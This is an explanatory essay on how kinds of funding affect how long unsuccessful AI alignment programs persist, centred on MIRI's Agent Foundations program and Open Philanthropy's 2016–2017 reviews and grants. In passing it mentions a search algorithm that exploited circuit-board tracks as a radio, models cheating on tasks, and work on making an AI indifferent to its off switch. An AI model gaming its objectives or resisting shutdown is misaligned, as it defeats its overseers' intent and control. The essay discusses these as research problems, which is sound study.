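# How Funding Affected the Persistence of Unsuccessful Alignment Research Programs

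## Research programs, results and the four kinds of money

Alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including those more capable than people, pursue what people intend. Since 2013, private donors, foundations, venture investors and AI companies have all funded alignment programs, several of which fell short of their goals. The best-documented case is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that turned to full-time technical research in 2013 with Agent Foundations, a mathematical program on how an ideal reasoning agent should work. MIRI relied on gifts and grants, while other teams relied on investors or a company's budget. The kind of money plausibly affects how long a doubtful program continues, because it determines who can stop the work and what evidence that person sees.

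A research program is a line of work that a team pursues over years, with a stated aim and a shared method. For example, a team might aim to reverse-engineer a neural network until a person can follow what it computes, and its method might be to isolate small circuits in the network and test what each one does. One failed experiment or weak paper is rarely enough to decide whether such a program is worth continuing.

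### Why the results are hard to check

Many alignment programs aim at AI systems that do not exist yet. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, contrasts this with work on making AI more capable, in which a team trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, changes the training and repeats. An alignment team would need to know whether a finished system does harm when it has the chance, but nobody can safely give a powerful system that chance. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and someone has to judge how much it reveals about the powerful system. The paper is mainly about research carried out by AI agents, but human researchers face the same difficulty. It also lists steering research, including deciding whether a direction deserves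 more effort, among the tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Funders have to make that decision when a grant comes up for renewal.

Some types of research are harder to evaluate than others. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorted research by how people can evaluate it. Some work changes a number that anyone can read, such as the rate at which a model cheats on its tasks. Empirical work often has no single number, but experiments can test its claims. If one team claims that a certain kind of training makes a model misbehave, another team can repeat the training. For what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal proofs help much by the time someone needs a verdict, so evaluators can only think and argue. His examples include MIRI's 2016 attempt to formalize reasoning under logical uncertainty. A mathematician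 can check the proof of such a theorem, but that does not show whether the theorem will help anyone align an AI system. Carlsmith adds that conceptual work sometimes becomes testable as AI systems advance, so a verdict of "no results" may come too soon.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one commenter argued that bad ideas are eventually abandoned when decisive tests exist, but that without such tests, people with bad ideas can rise within institutions and hire others who think as they do. The commenter offered no data, but an unsuccessful program could persist this way even if everyone in it is sincere.

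There are also practical obstacles to evaluating alignment research. When Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker later renamed Coefficient Giving, reviewed MIRI in 2016, it concluded that relatively few people clearly had the right context to evaluate MIRI's research. One of the five results it considered got no outside review because MIRI had not written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential.

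### Unsuccessful programs and the organizations around them

An unsuccessful program is one that missed its own stated aim, in the judgment of its leaders or of named reviewers. The definition specifies who judges because people use "unsuccessful" for different situations. Researchers may abandon their own program and explain why. Outsiders may judge a program weak while its researchers still believe in it. Or a program may be unresolved because it hasn't met its aim after years but nobody is ready to call it a failure.

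An admission of failure by a program's own leaders probably deserves the most weight, since they know the work best and gain little by disowning it. But it may come late. In *The Financing of Innovation*, a study of when funders stop paying for uncertain research, Bergemann and Hege (2001) note that researchers who receive bad signals may withhold them, either from overconfidence or to prolong the search deliberately. Outside reviewers have less reason to wait but also know less about the work. Open Philanthropy, for example, described its own low estimate of what Agent Foundations could contribute as "particularly tentative". An unresolved program does not count as unsuccessful under the definition, however much money it has used.

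A program is also distinct from the organization that houses it, since one organization may run several programs and several organizations may pursue one line of research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, uses the "research agenda" as its unit, which spans papers and organizations "in a messy many-to-many relation". It lists agent foundations as an agenda with ten outputs in the year to November 2025, which illustrates that a line of research can continue regardless of what any one team decides. The survey sensibly lists agendas known to be inactive separately from organizations without public output, since a team that publishes nothing may still be working.

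Funders often give general support, which is a grant to an organization as a whole rather than to a named project. These funders can shrink the organization by giving less, but they have no direct way to close one program while keeping another.

### Who can stop the work

Four kinds of money have paid for alignment programs. The table gives their typical terms; individual contracts depart from them.

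| Kind of money | Who decides on continuation | How often | On what evidence | Unspent money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor gifts | The organization's leaders and board; donors decide only on their next gift | Whenever the leaders choose | The leaders' own view of the research; donors see mostly public writing | Stays in the organization's reserves |
| Grants with renewal review | The funder's staff or a committee | At the end of a grant, often after one to three years | Progress reports, expert reviews, talks with the researchers | Depends on the grant agreement |
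| Venture capital | Investors and the company's board | At each financing round | Technical milestones, customers, the prospect of a profitable sale | Later rounds stay with the investors; earlier money stays in the company |
| Corporate budget | Executives | Each budget cycle, and at any time in between | Internal results, usefulness to products | Stays with the company |

When a program is funded by gifts, the people who run it decide whether to continue. Donors can decline to give again, but they cannot normally recall past gifts. The practical limit is the organization's runway, which is its reserves divided by its yearly spending. In 2016 MIRI had between $2.4 and $2.6 million in reserve and a budget of about $2 million a year, a runway of 14 to 16 months. Its executive director, Nate Soares, told Open Philanthropy that with a budget of $3–4 million and two years of reserves, he would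 spend no additional time on fundraising. At that time MIRI still needed its donors every year, and its growth plans assumed their continued support (MIRI 2016). A windfall, meaning a gift that is large relative to the yearly budget and that the recipient had not planned for, can remove that need for several years.

When a grant has a renewal review, the funder decides at the end of the grant whether to pay again, how much, and for how long. MIRI's 2016 grant was $500,000 for one year. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) describes a renewal of $3.75 million over three years, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) describes an award of $2,652,500 over two years, which a committee investigated. In some reviews, the funder can stop payments because of poor progress but can't reduce them. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*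 (2026) gives the example of the US National Institutes of Health, which uses annual progress reports to decide whether a project continues but sets each year's amount by the time since approval.

Venture investors buy a share of a company, usually through staged financing, with each round depending on the company's results since the last. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) gives an example. A startup needs $11 million and has a 1% chance of becoming worth $1 billion. Its expected value is $10 million, so an investor who funds it outright loses $1 million on average. A preliminary test would have a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the startup's chance of success to 10%. A bad result would mean the startup has no chance. With the test, the investor pays the $11 million only after a good result, when the startup's expected value is $100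 million. A 10% chance of that $89 million gain makes the test worth up to $8.9 million. All of that value comes from being able to decline to invest after a bad result, so an uninformative test would be worth nothing. Staging would therefore offer investors little protection in an alignment program whose yearly results mean little to outsiders.

Venture investors reinforce the option with contract rights to replace managers or abandon the company. The economist Paul Gompers studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed firms and found that investors monitored them more often in industries with fewer tangible assets and heavier research spending. Venture investors are still poor at predicting returns. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, looked at US startups that received a first early-stage round between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss,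 while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all gross returns. At one successful venture firm, the scores partners gave startups at the time of first investment had a correlation of only 0.1 with the eventual return. Venture investors eventually learn what a company was worth, but an alignment funder may never get an equivalent figure.

Investors also don't always stop funding a company when they should. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf list some reasons: pet projects inside the investment firm, a wish to look friendly to founders, and a policy of tolerating failure. In separate work, they describe a trade-off involving financing risk, the danger that later funding will dry up for reasons unrelated to the company. More money at the start protects a venture against a bad market but lowers the value of the option to stop. The same trade-off applies to a nonprofit's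 reserves.

A team on a corporate budget usually has no reserves of its own, so it can continue only as long as executives fund it. Bergemann and Hege treat research budgeting inside a firm as the same problem that venture investors and grantmakers face, which is deciding when to stop funding a project. Executives may see more of the work than an outside funder because the researchers are their employees. Executives also have other uses for the staff and computing power.

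### A simple stopping model

A small model, which simplifies the one in Bergemann and Hege, makes these differences easier to compare. A program is either sound or unsound, and the person who decides on its future believes that it is sound with probability p. A sound program succeeds in a given year with probability h. An unsound one never succeeds. Success is worth V, and a year of work costs c. The chance of success in the coming year is p × h, so another year pays while

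p × h × V > c

Dividing both sides by h × V gives the stopping threshold, c / (h × V). This is the probability of soundness below which another year is not worth its cost to whoever decides. (Bergemann and Hege express cost per unit of success probability, so their threshold is simply cost over reward, but the quantity is the same.)

A year without success lowers the belief according to Bayes' rule:

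new p = p × (1 − h) / (1 − p × h)

The numerator is the probability that the program is sound and had a year without success. The denominator is the probability of a year without success, whether or not the program is sound.

With the invented values p = 0.30, h = 0.25, V = $100 million and c = $5 million, the threshold is 5 / (0.25 × 100) = 0.20. After one unsuccessful year, the belief drops from 0.30 to 0.225 / 0.925, or about 0.243, and it keeps falling with each further unsuccessful year.

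| Years without success | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the program is sound | 0.300 | 0.243 | 0.194 | 0.153 | 0.119 | 0.092 |
| Expected value of one more year ($ million) | 7.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

After two years, another year is worth $4.9 million and costs $5 million, so the program stops. If the decision-maker instead counts the money at half its cost, the threshold falls to 0.10 and the program runs to the end of year five, even though the research and the evidence are the same.

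### What each kind of money changes

Gifts mainly change how expensive the work seems to whoever decides whether to continue it. Leaders who already hold a windfall do not have to persuade anyone to pay the next $5 million. If they also see no better use for the money, a year of work may seem cheap to them. The example represents this crudely by halving the cost.

A three-year grant leaves no decision to make at the end of year two, so the example program runs for three years. The grant need not have been a mistake, because at the outset three years offer a 17% chance of success, worth $17.3 million, for $15 million. If the funder cannot tell a good year from a bad one, the belief stays at 0.30, above the threshold, and the funder never stops. A grantmaker may also count benefits that arrive whether or not the program succeeds. Open Philanthropy, for example, supported MIRI partly to increase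 the supply of researchers interested in AI risk. If such benefits are worth $2 million a year, the net cost falls to $3 million a year, the threshold falls to 0.12, and the program runs to the end of year four.

Venture investors value success by what they can eventually sell, and they have return targets to meet. If they can capture only half of V, the threshold is 0.40 and they never fund the program. Bergemann and Hege get the same figure from a model in which the researcher could live off the funding without doing the work, so the researcher's share of the reward has to make honest effort the better choice. When the investor can observe the effort but cannot enforce it by contract, funding ends no later than when the belief has fallen to twice the efficient threshold. Funding also ends too early if the investor cannot observe the effort. Both results run against the usual worry that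 failing programs go on too long.

On a corporate budget, both the cost and the value can change. If executives put the cost of a year at $6.5 million because a product team wants the same staff and computing power, the threshold is 0.26 and the program stops after one year. If the research also helps to sell products, V rises and the program lasts longer.

Doubling V has the same effect on the threshold as halving c. If a program runs for five years, its length therefore doesn't show whether the backers thought too little about the money or cared a great deal about success. Only evidence of what they knew and said at the time can show which it was. The model is also too simple in ways that matter for alignment. It leaves out partial results, which in practice can raise the belief again, and it assumes that everyone recognizes success when it comes.

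### Persistence and the facts to compare

Persistence is the time between the first recorded negative judgment of a program and the end of its main spending. Long persistence is not necessarily an error. With the invented numbers, 56% of sound programs would have no results after two years, and 24% would still have none after five. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) models a more extreme case, in which a researcher chooses among several different projects. At most one can succeed, and each failure gives information about the rest, as when ruling out one route of transmission for a disease changes the odds of the others. In that model, a search worth starting is worth continuing until it succeeds, though there is some probability that it never will. A team that tries one approach after another within a program looks more like this researcher than like the decision-maker in the stopping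 model, who has a single project.

A comparison of actual programs needs the same facts about each:

- The money: how much, of which kind, over which years, and the runway where the figures allow it. Public figures have gaps. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) set out to help funders see what others had already funded and how much, and reported that this "proves to be hard".
- The first recorded doubt, with a date and the name of whoever expressed it. Private doubts leave no public trace, so measured persistence is likely to be too short. A team that loses faith two years before it says so looks two years quicker to stop than it was.
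- The end, meaning the end of the main spending. Papers can go on appearing after the staff have moved to other work.
- Who decided. The formal decision may hide the effective one, for instance when a board closes a program because a funder has declined to renew.
- What replaced the program: another program in the same organization, the same research elsewhere, a commercial product, or nothing. The case for stopping earlier depends partly on this, since the people and money that a program releases are only worth as much as their next use.

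## 2013 to 2016: the first outside review of an alignment program

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For several years its staff mainly wrote about AI risk and co-hosted a conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it changed its name and moved its main effort to mathematical research. It published a research agenda in December 2014. According to a note later added to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI renamed the agenda "Agent Foundations" in July 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda on machine learning. By September 2016 Open Philanthropy had reviewed the program in some depth and judged it weak, but had still given MIRI $500,000.

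### The problems MIRI chose

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argue that tests alone cannot justify trust in a system smarter than its designers, because it may find strategies that no designer imagined. Their small-scale example is a search algorithm meant to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. Its design used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal account of the problem an intelligent system has to solve, and wanted it before anyone built a system smarter than people.

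MIRI hoped to do for intelligence in general what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an idealized player that searches the full tree of possible moves. No computer can build that tree, but the idea explains what practical chess programs approximate.

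The agenda includes the questions of how an agent should make decisions and how it should model a world that contains it. Open Philanthropy's review covered two other topics, logical uncertainty and reflective reasoning.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that a reasoner could settle by calculation but lacks the time or computing power to. One example is the claim that the 10^100-th decimal digit of pi is 7. The digit is fixed, so ordinary probability theory gives the claim a probability of either 0 or 1, even though nobody knows which. A sensible reasoner would give it a probability of about 1/10 and make the probabilities for the ten possible digits add up to 1. MIRI wanted a general rule that assigns probabilities this way to any mathematical statement.

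Two of MIRI's 2016 papers each supplied part of such a rule. *Inductive Coherence* gives a procedure whose probabilities respect logical relationships, so the probabilities of claims known to exclude one another never add up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* gives a procedure that learns from observed patterns. After seeing enough digits of pi, it would assign the same probability to a distant digit being 5 as to its being 3. The simplest ways of getting these two properties turned out to conflict. MIRI's researchers then found a method that has both properties, which they named logical induction.

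Reflective reasoning is a system's reasoning about systems like itself. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares describe the aim as ensuring that an agent reasons reliably about its own future versions, even if those are far more intelligent. For example, an operating system might be allowed to rewrite its own code but never to overwrite one particular file. Before it installs a new version, it looks for a proof that the new version will leave the file alone. The new version will also rely on proofs when it installs updates, so the old version has to trust those proofs. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent logic of any real strength cannot prove its own consistency, so the old version can't establish in its own logic that everything its successor proves in that logic is true.

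*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, a 2015 paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, implemented a partial way around this in HOL, a logic used in proof-checking software. The first version of the system relies on an extra assumption strong enough to justify n generations of successors. The next version can justify n − 1, and so on. The designer can make n as large as they like, but the chain always ends after n generations.

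Both examples involve reasoners that manipulate logical statements, while modern AI systems are neural networks that learn from data. MIRI knew this, and Soares did not expect advanced AI to be logic-based. He used logic because mathematicians already had good tools for it, and he expected that a theory of reasoning under limited computation would help people design systems whose reasoning they understood. An outside reviewer mainly had to decide whether that expectation was reasonable.

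### A budget that depended on donors

MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015 and took in slightly less, $1.6 million, mostly from individual donors. For 2016 it projected expenses of $1.8–2 million and income of $1.6–2 million before any grant from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's $500,000 was the largest grant MIRI had ever received and its second-largest contribution of any kind. It came soon after a $300,000 gift from Blake Borgeson.

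MIRI's reserves covered little more than a year of this spending. Soares would have stopped spending additional time on fundraising once MIRI had a budget of $3–4 million a year, enough to pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and staff for operations, fundraising and security. He also wanted two years of reserves, or $6–8 million. He planned to put any money beyond that, ideally $5 million, into prizes for open technical questions in AI safety.

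### How Open Philanthropy ran the review

Nick Beckstead, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, led the investigation. MIRI sent him five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Three were the papers described above. The others were *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy, and logical induction, which nobody had written up yet. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection weighted toward work by newer staff, because a larger grant would pay for more new staff and it wanted to know what they would contribute. Leaving out older work also avoided papers that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, who was by then one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors.

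Christiano was at UC Berkeley. The other three advisors were Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Each paper had two reviewers from this group of four, who assessed how far it advanced MIRI's own agenda and whether more results like it would reduce the risk from AI. All four had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Open Philanthropy already wanted to fund work on the problems it described. They knew the field as well as almost anyone, but they were judging an alternative to research they had just proposed.

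Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as external reviewers. It asked them about things an outsider could be expected to assess, such as novelty, technical quality and how long a competent person would need to get similar results. Most of the papers went to two external reviewers. The HOL paper went to only one because few people had the right background. Logical induction went to none, so MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, who each wrote a review.

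Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, especially its relevance to safer AI, and talked with MIRI's staff many times. Finally, Beckstead, Dewey, the advisors and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, met for a day to compare impressions. They did not properly assess MIRI's machine learning agenda, which was only a few months old and had produced very little work.

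### Limited progress and doubtful relevance

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on Agent Foundations and that the program had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other directions Open Philanthropy might fund. Reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The review covered five selected results, which were only part of MIRI's work since 2013. After talking with its advisors, Open Philanthropy likened the five results together to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would do substantially better.

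The harshest technical comments concerned *Asymptotic Convergence*. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one external reviewer found gaps in the proof of the main theorem, though they suspected it was repairable with considerable effort. This reviewer thought an expert could replicate the results in a couple of weeks and write them up correctly in a month or two, while the other thought a competent graduate student could derive them in a day or two. They also disagreed about what was new, since one listed earlier work that already allowed for unbounded delays and the other believed this was the only paper to consider them. Even specialists in the nearest established field evidently had trouble relating the work to existing research.

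*Inductive Coherence* got better marks for writing and correctness but not for usefulness. Its procedure runs in double-exponential time, so even small inputs quickly become too much for any real computer to handle. Its guarantees also describe what happens eventually, given unlimited time. One advisor objected that a system that misses a pattern can be safe if it remains suitably uncertain, while a system with MIRI's guarantee could still be confidently wrong when it has to act. The advisor preferred work such as double Q-learning, which corrects a popular training method's systematic overestimates of how good a situation is.

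The HOL paper was the exception. Its external reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and considered the paper an important milestone toward the formal analysis of systems with some understanding of themselves. The reviewer also noted that nobody had yet tried the method on actual self-updating software. One of the advisors thought the paper was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research because they expected AI systems to rely on heuristics rather than proofs. The other rated it about as promising as other safety research they had seen proposed.

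The advisors also disagreed about the program as a whole. They generally doubted that solving its problems would be crucial for reducing AI risk. Some thought a solution could be beneficial, though difficult to reach, and some saw significant value in versions of the research direction if someone pursued them effectively. Christiano tended to be the most optimistic. The advisors came closest to agreeing that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

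### The $500,000 decision

Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 for MIRI for one year. If it had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible, it would have recommended about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It recommended less mainly because of the review. Open Philanthropy saw a case for anything between nothing and $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 as the figure that best signaled its attitude.

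Open Philanthropy still funded MIRI partly for reasons concerning the research itself. It was unsure of its own assessment, partly because MIRI had worked on these problems for years while few others did, and partly because Christiano, the most optimistic advisor, had also thought about them the longest. The work could be very valuable if the review was wrong, and traditional funders were unlikely to pay for it. The research might also improve, since most of the researchers were fairly recent hires and MIRI considered logical induction more impressive than its earlier results. MIRI had also begun its second agenda, described in Taylor et al. (2016), which explored eight research areas for aligning advanced machine learning systems.

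Other reasons would have held even if Agent Foundations had no value:

- MIRI could bring more researchers into the field without drawing many away from leading AI labs, and its unusual pessimism about standard approaches added some variety.
- It had written publicly about the value alignment problem since at least 2001. Advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that this early work deserved some support.
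- It had inspired or assisted other people doing useful work, and two of Open Philanthropy's grantees, the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC, had received substantial initial support from it.
- It shared many of Open Philanthropy's values, worked specifically on AI risk and had room for more money right away.
- Its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review, which Open Philanthropy thought merited a "participation grant", and the funder expected to ask for more of their time.

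Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* lists AI risk, and value alignment in particular, among the subjects on which Karnofsky's views had changed fairly dramatically in the years before. Early conversations with MIRI had helped lead Open Philanthropy to investigate the area, so the early work was a substantive reason.

Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. It worried that MIRI had little contact with academia and that only one staff member, a recent hire, had hands-on machine learning experience.

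A funder that loses faith in a program's main research can still fund the program for reasons unrelated to that research. MIRI announced the grant as support for both agendas, so part of the money would go to the research that the advisors had just rated poorly.

The funder did set a deadline of sorts. Open Philanthropy saw a strong chance of renewing the grant after a year but said it was unlikely to keep doing so two to three years later without a stronger case that the research was valuable. Elsewhere in the same write-up, the condition is looser. After two years it would probably reassess MIRI in more depth, and it would likely need a stronger case for Agent Foundations, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or new positive impact of some other kind. Under that version, MIRI could keep its funding without anyone changing their mind about Agent Foundations. (The renewal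 came in 2017, and it was larger.)

September 2016 is a reasonable date for the first recorded doubt about the program. Karnofsky's 2012 critique came before MIRI turned to full-time technical research. The 2016 write-up is an assessment of actual results by named people.

### MIRI's forecast and replies

Before the papers went out, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict how reviewers would respond. Soares published his answers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) and cautioned that he hadn't thought hard about the numbers.

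| Paper | Soares's forecast for external reviewers: good / meh / bad | Actual reception |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% / 65% / 25% | Strongly positive |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% / 35% / 40% | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | Clear enough, but of doubtful significance |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% / 57% / 35% | Little new, with problems in the proofs |

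He expected most reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* to call it well written and correct, but to wonder whether the mathematics was hard and what it was for. Open Philanthropy recorded MIRI's more general prediction that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had explained why in an email before the review. In his view, progress in AI safety mostly meant seeing a problem clearly enough to pose it. For example, an early proposal for making an AI system indifferent to its off switch had completely failed, but he counted it as a lot of progress because people could now see what was missing. He expected the techniques that would eventually matter to have very simple cores, and he thought a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem would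 believe they could have found those cores themselves. He saw a difficult proof as more likely a sign that MIRI was still confused.

After the reviews came in, Soares agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was particularly compelling on its own, that *Inductive Coherence* lacked natural examples, and that the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* was a bit lax. But he maintained that the conflict between the two methods was the interesting part, because attempts to resolve it had led to logical induction. His colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. MIRI called the reviews "generally negative" and cited logical induction as a reason to be more confident than the reviewers were.

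Soares did not change his position on other points. He answered the complaint about double-exponential running time by saying that the existing ideals of inductive reasoning were not computable at all, so an extremely slow procedure was progress. He disagreed with the objection that real systems would use heuristics, arguing that a heuristic approximating something that doesn't work probably won't work well either. He thought double Q-learning was good research but expected the machine learning community to do that sort of work without MIRI. He considered the finite chain of trusted successors helpful only in a sense, because it left the underlying problem of self-reference unsolved.

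The deeper disagreement was about AI in general. Soares agreed with the advisors that, by default, people probably wouldn't understand the reasoning of the first smarter-than-human systems in any principled way. But he thought this made alignment much harder than the advisors believed, and he was more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of AI came first. Five papers in mathematical logic could do little to settle either question.

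### What an unimpressed reviewer can show

MIRI's forecast largely came true, but this only weakly supports MIRI's explanation, because someone who thought the research was mediocre would have made the same forecast. The review is evidence about whether the progress is real only if real progress would change how reviewers are likely to respond.

A reviewer who is unimpressed with equal probability in both cases tells a funder nothing. MIRI's claim was weaker than this, since "likely whether or not" allows the two probabilities to differ. Suppose a funder starts out 50% confident that MIRI has made substantial progress. Suppose also that a reviewer would be unimpressed 80% of the time if it has and 95% of the time if it hasn't. (These numbers are invented.) After one unimpressed review, the funder's confidence is

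0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.46

The bad review barely changes the confidence that the program was making progress. A good review would raise it to 0.80 by the same calculation, because a good review is 20% likely if there is progress and only 5% likely if there isn't. Five independent bad reviews would lower it to about 0.30, but the actual reviewers weren't fully independent, because most of them lacked the same background. If that was why they were unimpressed, five reviews would provide little more evidence than one.

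The HOL paper counts somewhat against MIRI's account. Soares had given it only a 10% chance of a good external review, yet it impressed the reviewer, who had not talked with MIRI at length. Outsiders could evidently recognize some of MIRI's work as good, so their silence about the rest is slightly stronger evidence against it. But the paper extended an established line of research on proof-checking software, while the work on logical uncertainty did not belong to an established field. Reviewers can recognize skill more easily in an established field, so the exception is also roughly what we would expect if MIRI's account were right.

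Soares expected the advisors to be a more helpful test than the external reviewers. He gave *Inductive Coherence* a 45% chance of a "good" from them for progress on MIRI's own terms, and the HOL paper 50%. He also said he would be very surprised if an advisor understood both the paper and MIRI's reasons for caring about logical uncertainty, and still thought the paper had no bearing on the problem. The published reviews of the logical uncertainty papers came close to that result. One advisor thought *Asymptotic Convergence* hardly addressed the obstacle but wasn't sure what obstacle MIRI had in mind. Another thought it very possible that they had misjudged *Inductive Coherence*. The review is therefore only moderate evidence that progress was limited.

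It supports the doubt about relevance somewhat better, at least in the conditional form. An advisor can judge whether a theorem would help with systems built through deep learning regardless of how impressive they find it. The advisors' judgment could still be wrong, and their preference for machine learning research may have influenced it, but MIRI's prediction that readers would be unimpressed is no reason to discount it.

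If MIRI was right that papers couldn't convey its progress, a funder needed some other test. Beckstead had invited MIRI to suggest one, but Open Philanthropy found no compelling alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having. Soares expected MIRI's mathematical intuitions to become easier to judge as it built a record of solving or failing to solve problems. That test was fair but slow, and MIRI would need funding throughout. The first result it could offer was logical induction, which its researchers were still writing up when MIRI received the grant.

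## 2017 to 2020: grants grow while the research stays private

In September 2016, MIRI released its paper on logical induction and announced a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy renewed its support at $1.25 million a year, and by 2020 it was providing more than $4 million a year. Meanwhile, MIRI started a new program, which became its largest, and stopped publishing most of its results. In December 2020, MIRI's leaders announced that the new program had largely failed.

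### One very positive review

Logical induction is a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats these probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives a statement a probability of 30% has to buy or sell its share at 30 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another, so traders gradually learn which shares are worth $1.

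The prices are bad if a trader can keep making money from them. Suppose the reasoner pays 30 cents for a share in each claim that a distant digit of pi is a 7. A trader who sells it one share per digit owes $1 about one time in ten, so the trader gains an average of 20 cents a share and the total grows without limit. Only a price near 10 cents prevents this. Prices can also conflict with logic. If the reasoner is certain both that a program outputs 0 and that it outputs 1, a trader can sell it both shares for $2 and will owe at most $1.

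A logical inductor is, roughly, a reasoner whose prices can't earn unlimited profits for any trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and has limited possible losses. (Polynomial time means computing time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) Traders can still make some money while the reasoner learns. Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets this condition and proved that many desirable properties follow from the condition, including the two that MIRI's earlier papers had achieved only separately.

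They also called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing resources inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only eventually, with poor bounds on how long that takes. It could therefore still be confidently wrong when it has to act, which was also the advisor's objection to *Inductive Coherence*.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, sooner than it had expected to. It gave as a main reason a new review by an unnamed machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with similar credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It was willing to rely on one review because it already valued MIRI's history and distinctive perspective, and it would not have done so for just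 any lab. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement.

One good review can reasonably outweigh several bad ones. With the invented numbers used above for the 2016 review, five independent bad reviews lower a funder's confidence in MIRI's progress from 0.50 to 0.30. A good review then raises it to

0.30 × 0.20 / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.63

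because good reviews are rare when there has been no progress. How far the funder should move depends on how many people it asked. If four others had read the same paper without enthusiasm, the confidence would fall back to 0.46. Open Philanthropy described only the one new review.

Open Philanthropy also remained doubtful about the value of MIRI's research, given the balance of its technical advisors' opinions, although it now saw a more robust case that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder can hold both views if it is willing to pay for long shots. But the review mainly helped Open Philanthropy assess the work's technical quality, which it had found hard to judge. The advisors had also doubted that the work would matter for systems built with deep learning, and Open Philanthropy gave no sign that this doubt had eased.

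The increase was conditional on MIRI being able to raise the other half of its budget elsewhere, as MIRI explained in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017). Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organization's funding, so that its grantees would stay independent and would not collapse if it withdrew. In principle this made MIRI's other donors a second check on its work, but in 2017 those donors were unusually generous.

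### Cryptocurrency gifts and a growing budget

MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reports that MIRI raised $5.85 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total, and spent just under $2.1 million. About 42% of the money raised was cryptocurrency. An anonymous donor gave $1.01 million in Ethereum, Ethereum's inventor Vitalik Buterin gave about $765,000, and Christian Calderon gave $367,575 in Bitcoin. Three professional poker players gave about $296,000 more to match other people's donations. The year-end fundraiser coincided with a market high. According to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018), it raised $2.5 million, twice its highest target, from 358 donors, and two-thirds of the money was cryptocurrency.

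These gifts were windfalls. MIRI (2017) left large surprise donations out of its fundraising targets because it thought it unwise to count on them. It also raised its target runway from one year to a year and a half. It suggested that long-time supporters might consider giving to other projects that year, though it knew of none it considered a better use of an extra dollar.

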